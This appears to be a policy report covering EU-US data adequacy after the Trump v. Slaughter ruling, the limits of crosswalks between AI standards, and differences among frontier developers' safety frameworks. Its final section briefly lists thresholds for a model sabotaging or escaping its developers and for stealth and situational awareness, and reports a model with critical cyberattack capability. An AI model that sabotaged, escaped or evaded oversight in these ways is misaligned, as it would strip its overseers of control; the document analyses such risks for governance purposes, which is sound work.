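In January 2025 the White House removed the oversight board's Democratic members, which left the board unable to function, according to EU Law Analysis. Two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. A district judge ordered their reinstatement, but an appeals panel put the order on hold, and in July 2025 the full appeals court declined to reconsider the hold, according to MLex's *US appeals court denies en banc rehearing of stay on PCLOB firings* (2025). The appeals judges then waited for the Supreme Court to rule on a similar dispute about the FTC. *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) reports that the case was still before them in November 2026.

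The dispute began in March 2025, when Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, but did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. Slaughter sued and won at first, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 ruling that had upheld FTC commissioners' protection from dismissal.

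On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who must be able to dismiss those who exercise it for him. The FTC exercises that power because it makes binding rules, investigates businesses and sues them on behalf of the United States. The majority struck down the commissioners' protection from dismissal and overruled whatever remained of the 1935 precedent.

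The ruling has limits. On the same day, the Supreme Court upheld similar protection for Federal Reserve governors. The majority in *Slaughter* also left open whether Congress may protect members of specialised courts outside the ordinary judiciary. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of other agencies at will, but that the long-term effect is hard to predict.

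The European Commission correctly described the FTC's legal protection in 2023, but three years later that description was no longer true.

Surveillance law has changed too. According to CEPA's *US Supreme Court Jeopardizes Transatlantic Data Deal*, Congress failed to renew Section 702, the power behind PRISM, before its June 2026 deadline, although collection may continue until March 2027 under existing approvals. If the power lapses, Europeans' data may become somewhat safer from American agencies, but the agencies could still collect data abroad under Executive Order 12333, which has no expiry date.

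### noyb's case for withdrawal

The day after the ruling, Max Schrems's privacy organisation noyb wrote to the Commission. In noyb's *EU-US Data Transfers in light of the Trump v. Slaughter decision* (2026), Schrems argues that the two legal systems now contradict each other, because the EU treaties require an independent authority to supervise data protection and the US Constitution, as the Supreme Court now reads it, forbids one. A new president would not solve this. Either all EU member states would have to agree to change the treaties, or the United States would have to amend or reinterpret its Constitution.

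Schrems asked for an "orderly repeal" with transition periods, to spare companies a third sudden loss of their legal basis. He also announced that noyb was planning a lawsuit, which he called a last resort. On 9 July, TACD (2026), the coalition of consumer groups, asked the Commission to revoke the decision if it found American oversight insufficiently independent.

Schrems has a strong case on the FTC, because the Commission itself had written that an independent authority should be in place. His claim that the ruling applies equally to the oversight board and the Data Protection Review Court is harder to accept. The Supreme Court's ruling concerned agencies that enforce the law against private parties. The board examines government programmes and makes recommendations, and an American court could decide that this is not executive power.

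The review court's judges are protected differently, by the executive's own rules rather than by a limit Congress imposed on the president. In *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress*, Christakis, Propp and Swire reject the claim that the ruling applies equally to the complaints system and argue that whether transfers can continue does not depend on the FTC alone.

Schrems's other objection to the review court, that a president can revoke the order supporting it at any time, is more persuasive. But this was just as true in July 2023, so it is a reason to think the Commission was wrong from the start, and a repeal on that ground would not depend on anything the Supreme Court did. The oversight board's collapse is also weak evidence for him, because if the board never created more than "very limited transparency", as he writes, Europeans cannot have lost much protection.

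### The request for a review, and the officials' reply

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, took a more cautious position. In *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, a letter of 31 July, its chair, Talus (2026), reminded the Commission that the GDPR makes an independent foreign supervisor one of the key elements of adequacy, and that the Commission had expressly cited the commissioners' protection from dismissal. She asked the Commission to "closely assess" whether the ruling affected its decision, but did not ask for suspension.

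In *Why the EDPB's Letter May Ultimately Strengthen, Not Weaken*, Sean Sullivan of BBB National Programs argues that a fresh assessment could help the framework by giving it a firmer basis in evidence. His organisation sells dispute resolution to the framework's members, so it has an interest in the framework's survival, but he is right that a review need not end in repeal.

US and Commission officials responded at a privacy conference in November 2026. Alex Greenstein, who directs the framework at the US Department of Commerce, saw no practical impact. Duball reports that he said the FTC can still enforce the same law and pointed to its existing orders against companies and its commitment letters to the Commission. Greenstein added that before a complaint reaches the FTC, the company must respond, an independent dispute body can step in, and binding arbitration is available.

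He is right that the FTC's powers have not changed, but the Commission had required independence as well as powers. Suppose a social network has certified itself under the framework, and its owner is an ally of the president. FTC staff discover that it is selling European users' data despite its promises. The commissioners have the same power to sue as in 2023, but a commissioner who votes to sue can now lose her job for it, and the others know this when they vote.

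Neither Schrems nor Talus cites a case in which this has happened. The FTC's work may well continue as before, as Greenstein predicts. But unchanged practice would still be weak evidence in the Court of Justice, which in Schrems II looked for guarantees in law.

Greenstein's point about the other stages is weaker. According to recital 68 of the Commission's decision, people may seek remedies in any order, including by complaining straight to the FTC. Only arbitration requires them to try certain other remedies first. Most disputes may end at the company in practice, but the other stages partly depend on the FTC. For example, if there is credible evidence of a breach, the Department of Commerce sends the company a questionnaire. If the company fails to reply properly, Commerce refers it to the FTC or, for airlines, to the Department of Transportation.

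Regulators can also investigate without waiting for complaints. The FTC brought around 22 cases under Privacy Shield, some of them after it had used subpoenas on its own initiative to look for violations. A regulator's independence probably matters most in deciding whom to investigate, because hidden misuse produces no complaints.

Louisa Klingvall, a Commission official responsible for data flows, said that the ruling chiefly concerned how companies handle data, rather than government access to it, and that it did not affect other legal routes for transfers, such as the standard contractual clauses. The two earlier decisions were struck down because of government surveillance. But an adequacy decision requires sufficient protection in both areas, and the Commission had named the FTC as the main supervisor of how companies handle data.

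The other routes may not be entirely safe either. Wilson Sonsini's *SCOTUS Ruling Calls Into Question EU-U.S. Personal Data Flows* (2026) reports that companies using the standard clauses have generally assumed, in their assessments of American law, that the FTC is independent. They may now have to redo those assessments. One advantage of the clauses is that a European regulator can act against the company that sends the data, whatever happens at the FTC.

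Verfassungsblog's *Trump v Slaughter and Transatlantic Data Flows* (2026) describes a US repair of the gap as possible but unlikely. One option the Congressional Research Service lists for agencies in general is to require a supermajority for a commission to act, so that members of the president's party would need at least one vote from the other side. Such a rule would restrain a politically motivated lawsuit, but it wouldn't help Europeans if the president wanted the FTC to leave a company alone, because it makes inaction easier.

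### Why the decision is still in force

The decision restates the Commission's duty to monitor American protection and to act if that protection fails, as Dvoretzky, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026) explain in *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions for EU-US Data Transfers*. The Commission's first periodic review, in 2024, found the main elements of the framework in place. After the Supreme Court ruled, a spokesperson said the Commission had "taken note" and would analyse the implications. Newman (2026) reports in *EU Commission to study US court's Slaughter ruling* that, on 4 August, the Commission was going to continue to "carefully analyze" them. In November, nearly five months after the ruling, Klingvall described an "ongoing assessment".

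The Commission may be doing serious work in private, but it has strong reasons not to reach an unwelcome answer. Repeal would immediately burden thousands of companies and probably start a quarrel with Washington, while most of the people who benefited would never know it. Wilson Sonsini's lawyers consider repeal "unlikely in the current geopolitical context".

Repeal also becomes more disruptive over time as more companies join the framework, though the number of members has no bearing on whether the protection is adequate. In October 2025 the framework had more than 2,800 certified companies, and thirteen months later it had over 3,700 participants. If the two figures count the same thing, membership rose by about a third while the case for adequacy was getting weaker.

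The Commission can delay a reassessment more easily when the facts change in small steps. When the oversight board stopped working, the Commission could reply that the review court remained. When Trump dismissed the FTC commissioners, it could reply that American judges had yet to decide whether he was allowed to. After they had decided, it could reply that the problem concerned only the commercial side. Each reply is reasonable on its own. A better test would be whether the Commission would adopt the same decision today, knowing that one of the bodies it relied on had stopped functioning and that another had lost its legal protection. Perhaps it would, but it would have to rewrite recital 60 and explain why an FTC under presidential control is enough.

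The decision sets no deadline for the Commission to answer that question. The Commission cited the commissioners' protection as a reason for its finding, but did not provide for the finding to lapse if the protection disappeared. California's SB 53 contains a firmer duty to revoke. An expiry date would put the burden on those who want to keep the decision. The Commission used one in 2021, when it limited its adequacy decisions for the United Kingdom to four years. It extended them by six months in 2025, so an expiry date does not guarantee a strict review. But officials did have to act publicly to keep the decisions in effect.

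Without such a date, the task falls to the courts, which are slow. Schrems had still not filed his new case in November 2026. The Court of Justice ruled on his first complaint a little over 27 months after he filed it. If he filed in December 2026 and the case moved at the same speed, the Court would rule in about March 2029, nearly three years after the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*. Until then, unless the Commission acts or Latombe wins his appeal, companies can keep sending data based on a finding about conditions in July 2023.

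## Crosswalks between AI standards: what a matched row does and does not show

Many crosswalks between AI standards are just two columns of matched clause numbers and titles. They give no reasons for the matches, whereas an adequacy decision must give reasons that a court can examine. Nobody can appeal against a bad crosswalk, but a company can easily show a customer or regulator a table full of matches as evidence that one AI standard protects as well as another.

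### How NIST labels a match

The most careful public method comes from NIST, the US standards institute, in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (2024). Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan wrote it for cybersecurity and privacy documents, but they expect it to work for other subjects.

The mapper first writes down who will use the table and why, which kinds of provision it covers, and how exhaustive it will be, and then chooses a style. In the simplest style, which NIST calls a concept crosswalk, the mapper records only that two provisions are related, so readers have to study both documents to find out how they are related.

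The more informative style is a "set theory relationship mapping", in which the mapper gives every pair of provisions one of five labels. Suppose the second standard requires developers to test each new model for biological and cyber capabilities before release. The label depends on what the first standard requires:

| Label | What the first standard requires before release |
|---|---|
| Equal | Tests for cyber and biological capabilities |
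| Superset of | Tests for biological, cyber and chemical capabilities |
| Subset of | Tests for cyber capabilities only |
| Intersects with | Tests for cyber capabilities and for racial bias |
| No relationship | Data protection training for staff |

A developer that follows the first standard automatically meets the second one's requirement only in the "equal" and "superset" rows. The "subset" label is easy to misread. It means that the second standard covers everything the first requires, which helps only a developer that follows the second and wants to meet the first. Scarfone and colleagues advise mappers to examine pairs in both directions, even when they plan to publish only one direction.

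The mapper also gives one of three rationales for the label. A syntactic rationale compares only the wording of the two provisions, a semantic one their meaning, and a functional one the results of carrying them out. The choice of rationale can change the label. For example, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework has a provision on credentials for authorised "devices, users, and processes", and its Privacy Framework has nearly the same sentence about "individuals, processes, and devices". The two provisions intersect when compared syntactically but are equal when compared semantically, provided that "users" and "individuals" mean the same thing in both documents.

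The functional rationale comes closest to comparing outcomes, but the mapper only predicts what the two provisions would achieve, whereas a chicken exporter has to count the surviving bacteria. In NIST's glossary entry *Relationship*, the mapper "asserts" the label. The main protection against a wrong assertion is review by other experts, and Scarfone and colleagues want them to see a sample of the rows before the mapper completes the table.

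### Rows from published AI crosswalks

Most public crosswalks for AI don't use these labels. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* web page has about a dozen entries, with links to tables that match NIST's AI Risk Management Framework with other standards. The tables for ISO/IEC 42001 and for AI Verify, a testing framework from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), all use the simplest style.

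NIST (2025) published one such crosswalk jointly with IMDA. It matches AI Verify with NIST's Generative AI Profile, a supplement to the framework that suggests more than 200 actions. Some of the rows are very good matches. For example, NIST suggests devising a plan to halt development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk. To meet the matching check in IMDA's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, a company needs evidence of such a plan, along with other documents. A company that could truthfully say it meets this check would have done what NIST suggests.

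The row on dangerous capabilities is a weaker match. NIST suggests that developers write a test plan and a response policy before they develop highly capable models, and then periodically evaluate whether a model could misuse information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The crosswalk matches this action with AI Verify's check 4.4.1, which is mainly about assigning somebody who knows how customers use the model to review it after deployment. However, the check's list of evidence includes assessing, before deployment, whether people will misuse the model for cyberattacks or weapons information.

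The two provisions overlap, but they differ on timing and method. A thief can steal a model before its developer deploys it, so a plan that exists before development protects against more than an assessment that comes later. A company could also "assess" the risk of misuse in a meeting, without testing the model. Under NIST's labels, this relationship would probably be "intersects with", but the crosswalk shows only that GV-1.3-003 corresponds to Safety 4.4.1.

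The same table matches seven other NIST actions to check 4.4.1. The company answers that check with "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and may add an explanation, so a single "Yes" could look like progress on eight actions.

Microsoft supplied the crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001 that NIST hosts. One of its rows concerns Measure 2.7, under which an organisation evaluates and documents the security and resilience of its AI system. Microsoft matched this with seven parts of the ISO standard:

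- data for development and enhancement
- AI roles and responsibilities
- alignment with other organisational policies
- the impact assessment process
- objectives for responsible development
- documentation of design and development
- objectives for responsible use

None of these titles mentions security. An organisation might well deal with security under several of them, but it could also write a policy, assign roles and document its design without checking whether an outsider could copy the model's weights. Another row matches safe decommissioning of AI systems with a single item on operation and monitoring, which at best covers part of the task.

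Microsoft worked from the final draft of the ISO standard, and the table contains small errors. It labels item B.2.2 "AI policy" in one row and "Customers" in another. A reader who relied on the item numbers alone would not notice such errors.

Other tables are too coarse to support any conclusion about a particular safeguard. In an earlier one, NIST (2023) and IMDA match all of Measure 2, the part of NIST's framework on evaluating AI systems, with items from eleven chapters of AI Verify, from transparency to environmental wellbeing. NIST's list also has a table that covers the EU AI Act, but it dates from January 2023 and is based on the proposed Act, not the final text that the EU adopted in June 2024.

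Labels would help, but they can also mislead. The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AI 600-1* (2026) uses NIST's five labels to match the Generative AI Profile with a general catalogue of security controls. It labels the Profile's action on weapons and cyber testing a "subset of" a control on testing AI systems, and gives the match a strength of 10, compared with 5 for most of the rows around it. Under NIST's definition, the control should contain everything in the action. But the control only requires a company to test for security, resilience and compliance throughout a system's life, and does not mention biological weapons.

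The label makes sense for topics, because testing whether a model helps with biological weapons is one kind of AI testing. But it doesn't work for duties, because a company with a general duty to test can choose tests that have nothing to do with pathogens. A duty that covers a broader topic is often a weaker requirement, so a mapper who sorts provisions by topic will get the direction of the label wrong.

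### What the publishers say the tables are for

NIST posts these tables to help organisations use its framework. It warns that listing one does not imply that NIST endorses the other document or that "either resource comprehensively covers the contents of the other". The 2025 table is likewise meant only to help organisations align their work with American and Singaporean recommendations.

*Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, describes the 2023 table more generously, as a guide to how adopting one framework "can be used to meet the criteria of the other". That may be true of some criteria, but the table has no labels to show which ones, and its rows are too coarse to help a company much in working it out.

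The people who draw up a crosswalk may also have an interest in a good match. BSA, a software industry group, mapped its own framework to NIST's, as did Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association. It's reasonable for these bodies to do the work because they know their own documents best. NIST staff review each submission before posting it. Their published criteria require that the table contain no advertising, cover a document that is free to use online and reflect NIST's framework accurately, but not that it represent the other document fairly.

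### How "90% coverage" can shrink to 18%

Suppose two AI standards, A and B, contain 20 requirements each. A developer is certified to A, and a customer wants the developer to meet B as well. A consultant matches each of 18 requirements in B to one in A and reports "90% coverage." B's other two requirements, which have no match in A, are testing for dangerous capabilities and protecting the model's weights.

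The customer asks for labels, and the consultant sorts the 18 matched rows as follows:

- In 4 rows, the two requirements are equal.
- In 3 rows, A's requirement is a superset of B's, so A is stricter.
- In 5 rows, A's requirement is a subset of B's, so A is weaker.
- In 6 rows, the requirements intersect, so each contains something the other lacks.

The certificate for A guarantees that the developer meets B's requirement only in the first seven rows, so the customer can rely on 35% coverage (7/20). In the other direction, a developer certified under B could count the 4 equal rows and the 5 in which B is stricter, which would cover 45% of A (9/20).

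These figures treat all the requirements as equally important. The customer might decide that failing to test for dangerous capabilities, or failing to protect the weights, could do ten times as much harm as failing any other requirement. If each of these two rows has a weight of 10 and the other 18 have a weight of 1, the total is 38 (18 + 10 + 10). The table shows the results, including a compromise that gives half credit to the 11 rows in which A covers only part of what B requires:

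| What counts as covered | All rows equal | Two missing rows weighted 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Any matched row | 90% (18/20) | 47% (18/38) |
| Half credit for partial matches | 63% (12.5/20) | 33% (12.5/38) |
| Equal or stricter rows | 35% (7/20) | 18% (7/38) |
| Equal rows only | 20% (4/20) | 11% (4/38) |

The consultant did not make an arithmetical mistake. All eight figures describe the same two standards, and the consultant happened to report the highest.

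The weight of 10 is a judgment, and somebody else might choose 5, which would raise the 18% to 25% (7/28). Equal weights are also a judgment, and they are hard to defend if one row concerns staff newsletters and another concerns pathogens. Half credit can mislead too, because half of a safeguard may give no protection. A developer that restricts access to its model weights in the office, but not on the cloud servers that hold a copy, has not halved the chance of a leak.

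Coverage also depends on how finely the drafters divided the text. Suppose the body that wrote B splits one matched requirement, on staff training, into five shorter ones that all have matches in A. Coverage rises to 92% (22/24), although no developer has changed anything.

For severe risks, it is better not to average. A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's filters, so the developer's good record on the other 19 requirements does little to limit the damage. The consultant would have helped the customer more by naming the two missing requirements in one sentence than by giving any of the percentages.

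### Why two overlaps do not make a third

Companies rarely deal with just two standards, and it is tempting to join crosswalks together. If one table matches A with B and another matches B with C, a reader may assume that A matches C. With the label "intersects with", this does not follow, as a small example proves:

- A requires staff training and incident reports.
- B requires incident reports and access controls.
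- C requires access controls and tests for dangerous capabilities.

Suppose standards A and B both require incident reports, and B and C both require access controls, but A and C have no requirements in common. A developer can then do everything in A without doing anything C requires.

Some labels carry over when two mappings are chained. If A is a subset of B and B is a subset of C, then A is a subset of C. If A contains all of B, and B overlaps with C, then A must overlap with C. But if A is only part of B, and B overlaps with C, A may lie entirely in the part of B that C leaves out.

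Even "equal" is less dependable than in mathematics, because NIST's method allows provisions to be equal without being identical. If a mapper treats incident-reporting deadlines as equal when they are no more than five days apart, a 15-day deadline equals a 20-day one, and a 20-day deadline equals a 25-day one, but the 15-day and 25-day deadlines are not equal. Scarfone and colleagues give a related warning about another of their labels, "supports", telling readers not to assume that A supports B in the same way as B supports C.

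The published AI tables can be joined in this way. The 2025 table matches NIST's action on weapons and cyber testing with AI Verify's check 4.4.1. The AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) matches a block of AI Verify checks that includes Safety 4.3 to 4.6 with seven ISO/IEC 42001 controls on the life cycle of an AI system. An organisation certified under ISO/IEC 42001 may not have planned any tests for help with biological weapons, although the two tables together would suggest that it has. The seven controls have general titles such as "AI system deployment" and "AI system recording of event logs", and those on verification and monitoring could include such tests if the organisation decided to run them.

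The two tables also appear to use different editions of AI Verify. The 2024 table refers to a twelfth chapter, on organisational considerations, but the framework behind the 2025 table has only eleven. The content of check 4.4 may therefore differ between the two editions, and a reader who joined the tables by check number could not tell.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 does not satisfy the AI Act

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a quality management system, and ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for managing AI. In *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, Dhiman (2026) includes a table row that matches Article 17 to the standard's clauses on organisational context and leadership and to some of its controls. But he warns that treating an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as evidence of compliance with the Act is a "category error", for three main reasons.

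The first is that ISO/IEC 42001 certification covers how a company manages its AI work, while the Act's requirements apply to each high-risk system that a provider puts on the market. A company might have an excellent procedure for checking training data and still sell a recruitment tool whose data don't meet the requirements of Article 10.

The ISO standard and the Act also differ in how they determine which risks are serious. Under the ISO standard, an organisation assesses its risks and chooses controls to suit them. The Act lists uses that are high-risk by law. For example, credit scoring is on that list, so a bank that uses an AI system for it must meet the Act's requirements even if the bank's own measurements show little remaining risk.

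This difference affects the management system itself, which under Article 17 must include a strategy for complying with the Act, the risk management that Article 9 requires, and procedures for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. A company could add all of these to a system built for ISO/IEC 42001, and many probably will, but the certificate alone does not show that it has.

The third reason is that ISO/IEC 42001 lacks the legal status that Article 40 gives to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider following it meets the legal requirements it covers (a "presumption of conformity"). A provider certified to ISO/IEC 42001 still has to prove that it meets those requirements.

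Hernandez, Golpayegani and Lewis (2024), in *An Open Knowledge Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Concepts and Requirements*, considered ISO/IEC 42001 and related standards strong candidates for adoption in Europe. The European standards bodies instead drafted a separate standard for quality management under the EU AI Act, prEN 18286 ("pr" marks a draft), and released it for public comment in late 2025.

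In mid-2026, Dhiman described the harmonised standards as not yet adopted by the EU. Negotiators had agreed in May 2026 to delay the Act's rules on high-risk systems, and the slow arrival of the standards was one of the stated reasons. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

Even a finished quality management standard would not settle much about dangerous capabilities, because Article 17 concerns high-risk systems. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, which the EU Code of Practice covers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is also weak evidence about dangerous capabilities, because the standard covers general-purpose models only through its general controls.

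### What crosswalks are good for

The strongest argument for crosswalks is that they save work. Dhiman gives the example of a hospital system that decides which scans a radiologist should look at first. Its developer can do one risk assessment and use the results for Article 9 of the AI Act, two parts of NIST's framework and the impact assessment under ISO/IEC 42001. Without a crosswalk, three departments might each do much the same assessment. Developers of frontier models have the same incentive, and OpenAI has written a single document for two legal regimes.

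The savings could be considerable for small companies. Hernandez and colleagues cite an estimate of €193,000 to €330,000 for demonstrating compliance with the AI Act. A crosswalk would give a company a place to start, but it would save only some of that money, since the company must still meet any requirements the other standard doesn't cover.

A good crosswalk also shows gaps. The Secure Controls Framework's table has several rows labelled "no relationship", with the note "No applicable SCF control". One concerns the factors a company should consider when it sorts AI systems into risk tiers, including the possibility of malicious use. A company that relied on the SCF catalogue would learn from this row that it needed something more. A table without such labels tends to hide these gaps, because a mapper can nearly always find a loosely related provision.

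Standards bodies can also learn from the gaps. Scarfone and colleagues ask mappers to report ambiguous wording or duplication so that the next edition can be better. West, Hubbard and Friedman compared ISO/IEC 42001, AI Verify and NIST's framework for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law. They concluded that the three complement each other and recommended more work on new risks from frontier AI. If so, a company has reason to use more than one of them rather than treat any one as a substitute for the others.

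Finer comparisons are possible but take more effort. Hernandez and colleagues split the draft AI Act's duties for providers of high-risk systems into 118 requirements, to compare each with the template ISO uses for its management standards. They count a match as only partial if the two documents define a term differently, or if the law says "shall" where the standard says "should". The distinction between "shall" and "should" matters for Microsoft's table because most of its entries point to the guidance on controls in ISO/IEC 42001 rather than to the controls themselves.

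Hernandez and colleagues suggest that such mappings could support future equivalence agreements between the EU and other jurisdictions. The mappings could help in the same way the long questionnaire helps American meat inspectors, who use it to see where a foreign country's rules differ from American rules and so what to look for when they visit the slaughterhouses.

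## Developers' safety frameworks: similar headings, different thresholds and tests

A table comparing the frontier safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would show a match in nearly every row. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, examined the frameworks of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The paper lists nine recurring elements, such as capability thresholds, protection of model weights and conditions for halting development. All nine appear in the frameworks of these three companies, and in those of Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42.

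METR warned that some of the policies differ substantially and quoted them at length so that readers could see how. It did not present its list as a finding of equivalence. The list also goes out of date quickly. METR credited Anthropic with conditions for halting development based on version 2.2 of its policy, which Anthropic rewrote in February 2026. The heading "conditions for halting development" fits both versions, although the new one commits Anthropic to delaying development only in certain situations, for example when it has a clear lead over its competitors in building a highly capable model.

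### Three policies on biological weapons

The differences are easier to see in a single risk. The table below compares the thresholds at which each company calls for strong safeguards against people seeking help with a biological weapon. Anthropic's column comes from version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and OpenAI's from version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Google DeepMind's comes from version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), except for the threshold's definition, which METR quotes from version 3.0.

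| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help? | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Actors with low to medium resources |
| Compared with what? | No baseline stated | Unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 | A world without generative AI |
| To do what? | Make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe, and deploy it | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" in reference scenarios |
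| How does the company measure it? | It does not fix the tests in advance, but publishes its evidence in regular risk reports. | Automated tests with preset warning levels, deeper studies if needed, then an overall judgment | "Early warning" tests with alert levels, then further analysis |
| What safeguards follow? | Filters on what the model takes in and puts out, access controls, searches for ways around the filters, and security controls | Safeguards against misuse before release, and security controls, both to OpenAI's "High" standard | Measures that bring the remaining risk to an "acceptable level", a written safety case, and protection of the weights |
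| Who can make exceptions? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally judge whether the risk is acceptable. | The chief executive or a delegate decides, with or without the internal advisory group, and the board can reverse the decision. | The "appropriate governance function" can exempt low-risk releases from assessment. |

The thresholds in the first row nearly match, at least for Anthropic and OpenAI, since both companies seem to have the same sort of science graduate in mind. The thresholds in the third row differ more. OpenAI's covers creating the weapon, while Anthropic's also covers deploying it. Google DeepMind's is based on the harm that would result, so its staff have to estimate how many people would try, how many would succeed and how bad the attacks would be.

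Each company also has a second threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI set a higher one, mainly for novel weapons. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a lower one, called a tracked capability level, for risks that are significant but not yet severe. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's summary of the changes, the company also raised its security standard for misuse risks to cover threats from insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

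### One model, three verdicts

Suppose a company builds a model that can operate an automated laboratory. Given the name of a known, legally restricted pathogen, the model can produce it without human help. It can't design new pathogens, and it is no better than a textbook at explaining how to release a pathogen.

Under OpenAI's framework, this model would reach the highest threshold, "Critical." That threshold is mostly about novel threats, but it also covers a model that can be connected to equipment and complete the synthesis of a "regulated or novel biological threat" on its own. OpenAI would have to halt further development until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level.

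Anthropic would judge the model much less severely. A model crosses its higher threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need to develop a *new* weapon. This model can't design anything new, so it falls short. It might not cross Anthropic's lower threshold either, because it gives no real help with deploying the weapon. That is debatable, since making the pathogen may be the hardest part, and help with the hardest part is arguably help with the whole. But even if Anthropic decided that the model had crossed the lower threshold, it would only have to maintain its existing ASL-3 protections and could go on developing the model.

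Google DeepMind's verdict would depend on an estimate of the added risk. Suppose the model raises the yearly chance that some group obtains the pathogen from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and that one such group in 50 could release it effectively. The yearly chance of an attack then rises from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 5,000. If an attack would kill 10,000 people, expected deaths rise from 0.2 to 2 a year. The definition doesn't make clear whether "at severe scale" applies to the attack, which would certainly be severe, or to the expected increase, which is fewer than two deaths a year.

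NIST's label for these thresholds would be "intersects with". A regulator that accepted one framework in place of another would therefore accept a different, possibly opposite, decision about this model.

The consequences can differ even where the thresholds roughly agree. If a later model could replace the world-leading specialists, OpenAI would still have to halt development. Anthropic would apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses and share its concerns with policymakers. It recommends that the whole industry adopt protections strong enough that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to get reliable help from the model, but it does not promise to meet that standard alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a review by an AI governance research centre, counts the ASL-3 protections among the measures Anthropic will take whatever its competitors do.

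### The comparison with other models

The choice of baseline can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. In a hypothetical trial, biology graduates attempt a laboratory task with a harmless organism, and 8% succeed using the tools of 2021, 20% using the best AI models of 2023, and 30% using the new model. The success rate with the new model is nearly four times the 2021 rate but only one and a half times the 2023 rate. If the company regards a doubling as "meaningful" help, the model crosses the threshold against the 2021 baseline but not against the 2023 one.

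OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 as the baseline for its lower threshold, while Anthropic uses the best models of 2023 for its higher one. Anthropic could therefore use an OpenAI trial for that threshold only if the trial added a group of participants working with the 2023 models.

A fixed baseline year at least doesn't change with each new model. If a company compared each model only with the one before it, four successive 1.4-fold increases in the success rate would all count as modest, although together they would raise it from 8% to about 31%.

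None of the three companies defines its biological threshold that way. But all of them let competitors' models into the decision at a later stage, when they judge whether the safeguards are good enough:

- Google DeepMind reasons that if other publicly available models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk. It may also treat its security as adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models.
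- OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It must announce the change, judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and remain more protective than the other developer.
- Anthropic may also argue that its models add little to a risk that already exists. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report as well.

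These clauses are sensible in principle, because if anyone can already get the same help from an unprotected model, a strict filter mainly inconveniences honest biologists. But under each clause, a developer compares its own protection with a competitor's, often without inside information, when finding the two about equal would let it release a product. OpenAI's condition is the firmest of the three, although it sets no minimum margin for "more protective". If a competitor's filter stops 50% of dangerous requests, an OpenAI filter that stops 55% would satisfy the condition. The competitor could then cite OpenAI's new level as the industry norm and lower its own.

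### Cyberattacks and loss of control

The frameworks differ even more on other risks:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | A "High" and a "Critical" threshold | A critical capability level |
| Automated AI research | AI progress at double the normal pace, or a model that can replace all the company's researchers | "Critical" at five times the pace of 2024, or a superhuman AI researcher | Critical capability levels |
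| Sabotage or escape by the model itself | A threshold that depends on the model's abilities, its access and how far people rely on it | No thresholds, only "research categories" that can trigger extra safeguards | A tracked capability level for stealth and awareness of its situation |

The empty cell for cyberattacks is recent. METR had listed cyber operations among the risks covered by version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic says it limits the policy to the catastrophic risks it considers most important and addresses further legal requirements in separate documents, so the gap does not mean that it ignores hacking. But a model could reach OpenAI's highest level for cyberattacks without crossing any threshold in Anthropic's policy.

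OpenAI already has such a model at its highest level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached it. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

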